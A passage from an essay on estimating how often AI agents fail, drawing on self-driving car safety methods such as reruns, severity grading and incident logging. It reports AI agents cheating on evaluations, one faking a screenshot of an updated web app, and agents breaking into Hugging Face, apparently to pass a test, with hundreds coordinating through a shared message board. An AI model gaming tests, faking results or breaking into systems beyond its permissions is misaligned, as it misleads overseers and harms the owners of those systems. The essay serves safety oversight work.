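Forecasting should probably be easier for agents than for cars, because a developer can run the same agent on the same task thousands of times. After a test driver took over, Waymo had to model how other road users would have reacted if the driver hadn't. But an agent's developer can often restore the files and messages the agent had before an error and rerun it from that point. By the rule of three, 30,000 independent runs without a failure would put the failure rate for that task below one in 10,000, with about 95% confidence. The developer can also make failures more likely by corrupting the agent's inputs or breaking its tools.

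A few months before the Hugging Face break-in, testing revealed a plausible precursor. According to LawAI, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. One model, asked to update a web app, produced a screenshot of a fake version instead. That harmed nobody, but OpenAI's agents later broke into Hugging Face, apparently also to pass a test without doing the work. The cheating was a warning, like Tesla's harmless crash in Culver City. METR's finding still wasn't enough to estimate the probability of a break-in, since models evidently cheated many times without one.

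The public figures from the break-in also show why a large number of runs can be misleading. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board the agents were using, and that 700 joined the attack. If all 700 were among the 1,200, the failure rate was 58%, and if the agents had acted independently, the 95% confidence interval would be 56% to 61%. But the agents ran on two models and could read the same messages, so their decisions were closer to one failure repeated 700 times, like the seven Waymos that drove into the same construction zone. A second test might have produced no attack.

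Reruns can therefore provide enough data on failures that somebody has thought to test, if the test conditions resemble real use. They are much weaker evidence about billion-dollar failures. Ruling out the rarest failure in the invented example would take 30 million runs without a failure, each including the circumstances that cause it.

### Lessons that survive the transfer

Grading minor events by potential severity transfers best, because it doesn't require a rate or a stable ratio of minor to serious events. The person grading an event would consider what else the agent could have reached with the same behaviour. Deleting the wrong table in a disposable copy of a database does no damage, but it has high potential severity if the agent also has the password to the live database. The grader should count a safeguard only if the agent can't override it, such as a limit on its permissions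 rather than a written instruction not to touch the live database.

Companies also need to record exposure, including the tasks that go well. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. If companies also count tasks by type and by the access the agent had, they can calculate incident rates. They should store all of these records where the agent can't edit them.

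Treating updates as breaks in the record matters even more for agents than for cars, because so many kinds of change count as updates. Pan and colleagues would require retesting the affected parts after a change to the model, the prompt, a tool or a workflow. Some agents also keep memories between tasks, so they change a little with every task, and restarting the count each time would leave no evidence. A workable compromise is to log the agent's configuration with each task and restart the count when a change gives the agent new abilities or access, because an old record of harmless errors is least likely to apply then.
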